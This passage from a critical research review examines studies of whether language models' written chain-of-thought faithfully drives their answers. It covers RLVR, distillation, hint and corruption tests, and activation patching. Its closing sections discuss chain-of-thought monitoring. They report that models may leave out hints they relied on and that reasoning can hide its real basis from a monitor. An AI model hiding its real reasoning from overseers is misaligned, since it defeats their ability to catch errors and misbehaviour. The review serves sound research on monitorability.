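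Corrupting the thinking never lowered accuracy by more than 1.5 points, and no drop was significant. (The paper's text gives 33% as the share of tasks on which DeepSeek-R1's thinking mattered, but its results show none.) The thinking may still affect the answer through the visible steps, but this test would miss that effect because it held the steps fixed. They had already been written from the original thinking, and they usually contain everything needed for the answer. To detect the effect, the researchers would have had to corrupt the thinking and let the model write new steps, which they did not do.

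The same design may understate the influence of the visible steps. DeepSeek-R1's average R-ATE for corrupted steps is 26%, compared with 55.9% for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which has fewer causal chains. On MATH500, the figures are 10.8% and 70.5%. DeepSeek-R1's thinking was left intact when its steps were corrupted, and vice versa, so either could have made up for the other. Corrupting both at once would show how much the answer depends on the written reasoning as a whole.

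### Distillation

A comparison of three models with the same base model avoids most of these problems. QwQ-32B has five causal chains, while Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and the distilled R1-Distill-Qwen-32B have three each. *Correlation or Causation* takes this as evidence that RLVR improves the causal structure and that distillation makes no difference.

The second half of that claim depends on an arithmetic error. The paper gives the average R-ATE of the steps as 55.9% for the ordinary model and 53.3% for the distilled one, and calls the change minimal. But the distilled model's six results average 68.4%. On LogiQA, the effect of its steps and thinking was 52.8%, compared with 6.7% for the ordinary model's steps. The instruction's average effect fell from 5.3% to 2.5%. By the study's own standard, the distilled model improved on both measures. The number of causal chains does not reflect this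 because small instruction effects, 2.3% on Multiplication and 2.6% on LogiQA, were statistically significant. Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, likewise found that distilled models rely heavily on their chains of thought, while other reasoning models often use theirs to justify answers they have already reached.

### Reinforcement learning with checkable answers

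QwQ-32B and its relatives differ in more than one way, so the researchers also ran RLVR themselves. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small ordinary model, for 2,000 steps on mathematical word problems using the GRPO algorithm. For each problem, the model writes several solutions, a program checks the final answers, and training favours solutions that score above the group's average.

| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Before RLVR | After RLVR |
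|---|---|---|
| Causal chains (of 6) | 1 | 4 |
| Average R-ATE of steps | 61.2% | 58.7% |
| Average R-ATE of instruction | 7.5% | 5.5% |
| Accuracy | 59% | 62% |

FOLIO was already a causal chain, and MATH500, ProofWriter and LogiQA became causal chains too. The two new logic tasks are the more interesting gains because the training data contained only mathematics. But the answers did not become more dependent on the steps. The steps' effect fell from 90.2% to 72.9% on MATH500, the task closest to the training data, and by more than ten points on ProofWriter and FOLIO. All three new causal chains appeared because the false hint no longer had a significant effect. On LogiQA, the hint's effect fell only from 3.1% to 1.9%, but on Addition it nearly tripled, from 7.2% to 20.4%.

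A second run, which started from the untuned Qwen2.5-3B base model, is better evidence for RLVR. Over 2,000 steps, the average effect of the reasoning steps rose from 41% to 65%, and that of the instruction fell from 56% to 15%. Most of this change came in the first 600 steps. Some of it may reflect the base model learning to answer in the expected format, but both effects moved far in the right direction. However, the number of causal chains went from zero to one, back to zero, and then to only two, which is hard to reconcile with the abstract's statement that the causal relationships "consistently improve" during training.

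To explain why RLVR might help, the researchers measured how easily irrelevant details mislead a model. They had GPT-4.1-mini insert one or two useless numerical conditions into each MATH500 problem. For example, a question about the function f(x) = (3x − 2)/(x − 2) now also states that a = 7 and b = −5. During training, the share of its original accuracy that Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct lost on the altered problems fell from 39% to around 17%.

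Across both runs, this loss tended to fall as causal chains increased. The correlation was −0.68, with a p-value of 0.065, which the paper calls robust evidence of a tight link. That p-value is above the usual 5% threshold and the stricter 1% threshold used for the study's own interventions. There are only eight checkpoints across the two runs, and two of them are starting points, where both changes are zero by definition. Checkpoints from the same run are also not independent, and two quantities that both drift during training will correlate whether or not one affects the other.

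To compare RLVR with distillation directly, the researchers trained the 3-billion-parameter base model with each method on the same mathematical dataset. The distilled model scored higher on the original MATH500 problems, but the RLVR model scored higher once the irrelevant numbers were added. In a separate pair of 1.5-billion-parameter models, applying RLVR after distillation raised both scores and narrowed the gap between them, though it remained substantial.

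## Whether the tests measure faithfulness

The Westlake tests measure how much a model's answers depend on its written steps and on the wording around the question. Researchers have disagreed since 2023 about whether this amounts to faithfulness. That year, two groups published the experiments that Bao and colleagues adapted and combined. Miles Turpin and colleagues put misleading cues in the prompt and found that models changed their answers, then wrote plausible reasoning that left out the cues. Lanham and colleagues altered the reasoning itself.

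### Dependence and faithfulness

Bao and colleagues expect a causal chain to produce faithful reasoning, and think a common cause or full connection may produce unfaithful explanations. As confirmation, they cite the false hints that changed GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy on Addition, Multiplication, ProofWriter and LogiQA, none of which they classify as a causal chain. But the hint tests helped to classify those tasks, so the same tests cannot also confirm the prediction.

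The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* that such experiments address an easier question than the one people care about. Researchers don't know how a model reached its answer, so they can't check whether the chain of thought reflects that process. They can only test whether the answer depends on anything besides the written steps. According to the post, a strict path from question to steps to answer is neither necessary nor sufficient for faithfulness.

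Steps can be faithful even if the answer does not depend on them. A model may solve an easy problem before writing anything, then report the same work in both the steps and the answer. Changing the steps would not change the answer, yet the steps would be accurate. Dependence also does not guarantee faithfulness, because the answer may depend on the steps in a way that readers cannot see. For example, a model could argue for an answer on one ground while its choice of words encoded another, so that the answer depended entirely on a text that gives the wrong reason for it.

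The case of the easy problem could explain GPT-4's results on LogiQA, where the tests found no dependence but the steps and answers almost always agreed. It does not explain the results on Addition, where GPT-4 usually wrote incorrect steps before the correct sum. Those steps cannot have been an accurate report of how GPT-4 reached the sum.

How much a model's answers depend on its written steps may also partly reflect how capable the model is. Lanham and colleagues compared models of different sizes by how often writing out steps changed the answer. A weak model that favours one option whatever the question will often give the same answer with or without the steps, and so seem to ignore its reasoning. Bentham, Stringham and Marasovic (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the comparison on three other families of models and corrected for this bias. The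 smaller models then looked much less unfaithful, and the corrected measure correlated strongly with accuracy (R² = 0.74).

Bao and colleagues cite this work as a reason to doubt Lanham's measure, but do not discuss whether it applies to their own. Their causal types, at least, do not simply follow accuracy. GPT-4 averaged 80.7% on the six tasks and GPT-3.5-Turbo 57.2%, yet each had two causal chains. The sizes of the effects are more open to the objection, since a less accurate model has less accuracy to lose.

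One reason to expect faithful steps on hard problems is that, as nostalgebraist points out, a model that needs several calculations in sequence has to pass the intermediate results through the text it writes. Models don't normally get the same benefit from writing a row of dots. According to two 2025 studies cited in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform well. This fits GPT-4, whose answers depended on its steps only in the tasks where it needed them.

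### Ignoring a wrong step

Corrupting the reasoning steps on GSM8K removed nearly all of GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy but almost none of GPT-4's. If faithfulness means following the written steps, GPT-3.5-Turbo was the more faithful model, but it also got answers wrong by following arithmetic errors it hadn't made.

nostalgebraist illustrates the problem with a person whose voice a machine controls. The machine makes them say that everyone in France speaks Italian, then releases them just as they are about to name the main language of Paris. If they say "French", they contradict their own stated reasoning and count as unfaithful. To pass the test, they have to say something they know is false.

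GPT-4 still got 93.2% of the GSM8K problems right with corrupted steps, but only 49.6% when it had to answer directly, so it can't just have known the answers and ignored the text. It may have redone the calculations after reading the corrupted steps. Or it may have followed the method in those steps but taken the correct numbers from the question, in which case even the corrupted steps helped. Accuracy alone cannot distinguish these possibilities.

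The choice of corruption matters too. Bao and colleagues tried mixing up names and reordering the steps, but dropped these versions because they typically made the models start a new line of reasoning. For the logic tasks, they negated the end of the chain because changes to the beginning or middle had little effect. This is a sensible way to test whether the steps can influence an answer, but it means they chose corruptions partly because models followed them. Other choices would probably have produced fewer arrows from steps to answers.

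Newer models usually recover from such errors. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) had 13 models finish partial solutions to GSM8K problems. Each partial solution was either correct or contained one false calculation, such as 9 × 4 = 15. Across 100 problems, the error lowered accuracy by an average of 18 percentage points. Accuracy fell from 80% to 22% for Ministral 3B and from 95% to 39% for Gemma 3 4B, but only from 99% to 92% for GPT-5.2, and it did not fall for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

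Models that recovered did so in different ways. On one problem, Gemini 3 Flash and Mistral Large both reached the right answer despite a wrong figure in the partial solution. Gemini corrected the figure and noted that the partial solution contained a typo. Mistral offered to correct any mistakes and recalculated everything, but never identified the error.

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, interrupted nine open reasoning models partway through their own reasoning. They inserted a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact or an irrelevant paragraph from Wikipedia, among other things. The models nearly always recovered, often after expressing doubt ("Wait, no, that's not quite right"). Recovery took extra text: QwQ-32B's reasoning grew by 16% after a wrong step and 167% after the Wikipedia paragraph. The researchers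 used only problems that all the models had already solved, so the results may not hold for problems near the limit of a model's ability.

A paraphrase that kept the meaning of the earlier reasoning lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change. It removed expressions of doubt, and the models continued in the same confident style. A test based on accuracy would count this drop as an effect of the reasoning steps, even though their content was the same.

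Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tried to distinguish the ways a model can respond to an error. They took questions that Gemma-2-9B had answered correctly, altered one step in its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and made the model continue. An AI judge then decided whether the model had silently bypassed the error, openly corrected it or followed it to a wrong answer.

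| Task | Original accuracy | Silent bypass | Open correction | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The altered step led to a wrong answer more often on tasks that were harder for the model. The split between silent bypass and open correction is much less certain. When Jia and Mu changed the judge's instructions, the share of recoveries classed as silent ranged from 4% to 89%. Two human annotators agreed with each other on 97.4% of a sample of 500, and they labeled many of the judge's "open corrections" as silent.

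Jia and Mu conclude that task difficulty matters far more than the type of error. But on multistep arithmetic, numerical errors led to wrong answers in 64.5% of cases, and verbal errors, such as a confident false claim, in less than a quarter. This difference complicates comparisons between the Westlake tasks, because Bao and colleagues changed digits in the mathematical problems and negated statements in the logical ones.

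### The route from question to answer

The path that nostalgebraist discusses starts with the question, but the Westlake causal graph starts with the instruction. Bao and colleagues never vary the question, so they cannot measure its direct effect on the answer. Even in a causal chain, the model might use the question directly to derive the answer. Their definition allows this, since it requires only that the steps determine the answer for a given question.

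Researchers could test this route by keeping the steps and changing the question, for example by putting the steps for adding 625,126 and 542,611 under a question about two other numbers. An answer that matched the new question would show that the model had bypassed the steps. GPT-4's recovery on GSM8K suggests that it drew on the question, but none of the four structures includes an arrow from the question to the answer.

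Another gap is that Bao and colleagues added the hints only after the model had written its steps, so the steps could not mention the hints or argue for them. In Turpin's experiments the cue came first, so the model could use its steps to argue for the wrong answer.

If a model builds a case for the hinted answer and its answer follows from that case, the hint affects the answer only through the reasoning steps. This is a causal chain, the study's ideal, even though the reasoning doesn't show why the model favoured that answer. The Westlake tests cannot detect a hint that shapes the reasoning from the start, though they can detect one that overrides finished reasoning.

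Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic looked for the second kind in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Reasoning models that used a hint often acknowledged it less than 20% of the time. Jia and Mu cite this as evidence of unfaithfulness, along with a 2025 finding by Iván Arcuschin and colleagues that models reason unfaithfully even on ordinary prompts not designed to mislead them. DeepSeek-R1's strong resistance to false hints in *Correlation or Causation* doesn't contradict either result, because those hints came too late to influence its reasoning.

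### Stricter causal tests

A change in accuracy shows that an intervention had some effect, but not that the model used the content of a particular step. Similarly, *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) argues that tests of a whole chain can show whether it affects the answer, but not how much the model depends on each step.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, tested individual steps. They gave small Qwen3 models a list of facts about invented names, each in the form "the r of X is Y". The models had to follow a chain of two to six of these facts and write down every name they reached. For each step, the researchers prepared a second prompt with one fact changed, so that the step led to a different name and then to a different final answer, known in advance.

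They then used activation patching, which copies a model's internal values from one run into another. They inserted the values for the new name where the model had written the original one. If the final answer changed to the one they had predicted, they counted the answer as depending on that step.

In Qwen3-4B, 76.9% of steps passed this test, while patching a random position produced the predicted answer only 11.3% of the time. Patching the fact in the prompt instead of the written step produced it 83% of the time, so patching the step had about 93% of the effect of patching the prompt. (The paper reports 96%, which doesn't match its own figures.) In the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, only 54.8% of steps passed, and the rate fell from 68.4% with two links to 29.7% with six. That decline differs from Jia and Mu's finding that steps matter more on harder tasks.

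When Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane edited the name in the text, Qwen3-4B gave the predicted answer 88.2% of the time. They conclude that text editing, the kind of intervention Bao and colleagues used, overstates how much the steps matter, especially on easy problems. Some of the gap between text editing and patching may instead arise because patching is a weaker intervention. It changes the model's internal values only from one layer onwards, so earlier layers still contain the original name, and the model can use it when writing later text. The task also made the model write every step in a fixed format, which may not represent ordinary reasoning.

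Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, reached a less favourable result with 12 open reasoning models and 7,186 problems. They placed a flawed argument at the start of the model's thinking and let it continue. They counted a model as faithful on a problem if it met two conditions. First, its reasoning and answer had to support the same conclusion within each run, with or without the flawed argument, unless the model explained the change. Second, adding the flawed argument had to change the conclusion of either the reasoning or the answer. The models failed at least one condition in 49.7% of cases, and did worst on code and mathematics.

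This scoring penalizes models that recover from a flawed argument. A model that silently drops the argument and gives the right answer fails the first condition. A model that openly identifies the flaw can pass the first condition, but if it then returns to its original reasoning and answer, it fails the second because nothing has changed. Von Recum and colleagues counted the same behaviour as robust in their experiment. The 49.7% therefore includes some responses that a user would probably want.

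The scoring may also explain why studies seem to disagree about RLVR. Han and colleagues found that adding it after supervised fine-tuning lowered faithfulness from 60.1% to 46.3% in MiMo-7B and from 61.4% to 50.9% in Olmo-3-7B, but *Correlation or Causation* credits RLVR with strengthening the causal structure. Training that rewards right answers may teach a model to reject misleading text. A model that rejects a false hint in the Westlake tests is scored as closer to a causal chain, whereas one that rejects a flawed argument in *RFEval* can be scored as unfaithful.

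Han and colleagues also found almost no correlation (0.09) between faithfulness and accuracy after controlling for the model and task. This does not refute Bentham and colleagues, because controlling for the model removes the differences between stronger and weaker models that they studied.

A training experiment offers one explanation of why models come to ignore their steps. In *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026) trained tiny language models from scratch on arithmetic modulo 97. Each example had a problem (such as 2 × 9 − 19), one intermediate step (18 − 19) and an answer (96). The researchers randomly corrupted some of the problems and some of the steps but kept the answers correct. After training, they replaced a number in the model's step and checked whether the answer changed.

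When few of the training steps contained errors, the models calculated the answer from the steps. Once the error rate in the steps passed a threshold, they began to skip them and work from the original problem. With errors in 1% of problems and 10% of steps, a model first learned to use the steps, then became uncertain when a step and the problem disagreed, and finally ignored the steps. With errors in 10% of problems and 1% of steps, it kept using the steps. The models also kept using the steps at higher error rates when the original problem was harder to solve directly.

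This resembles the Addition result, where GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote unreliable column sums but was good at giving the total directly. But these were three-layer models trained on a single kind of problem, so the resemblance doesn't show that GPT-3.5-Turbo learned to skip steps in the same way.

Wang and colleagues cite the preprint and COLING version of the Westlake paper as two separate works. They cite both as evidence that correct answers can follow incorrect reasoning and vice versa, and as examples of intervention-based tests, alongside Turpin and Lanham. They also say existing work lacks a principled framework for faithfulness. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, von Recum and colleagues, and Han and colleagues address closely related questions without citing the Westlake study.

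### Relying on written reasoning

These disputes matter because developers hope to catch errors and misbehaviour by monitoring what models write as they reason. Jia and Mu see a basic problem with this, because a model may ignore its written reasoning on easy tasks, making it useless to a monitor, and may follow a wrong step on hard tasks before the monitor can intervene.

Neither half of the argument is decisive. A model that ignores an error someone else inserted may still describe its own work accurately when nobody interferes. A developer can also hold back an answer or action until the monitor has read the reasoning, although this causes a delay.

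*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, a 2025 paper by Fazl Barez and colleagues, argues for caution. nostalgebraist accepts that written reasoning can omit or misstate things, but argues that it is still unusually useful evidence. Other methods for studying a model's internal workings have similar failures, because when researchers alter one part of a model, another may compensate, but researchers still use those methods.

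How much a monitor can learn also depends on what it is looking for. If a model needs written steps to carry out a long plan, important parts of the plan should appear in them, but a hint that changes a single answer can leave no trace. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane recommend treating scores from text-editing tests as upper bounds on how far the written steps determine the answer. Even a perfect score would not rule out a hidden hint, because a model can follow its steps exactly after the hint has shaped them.
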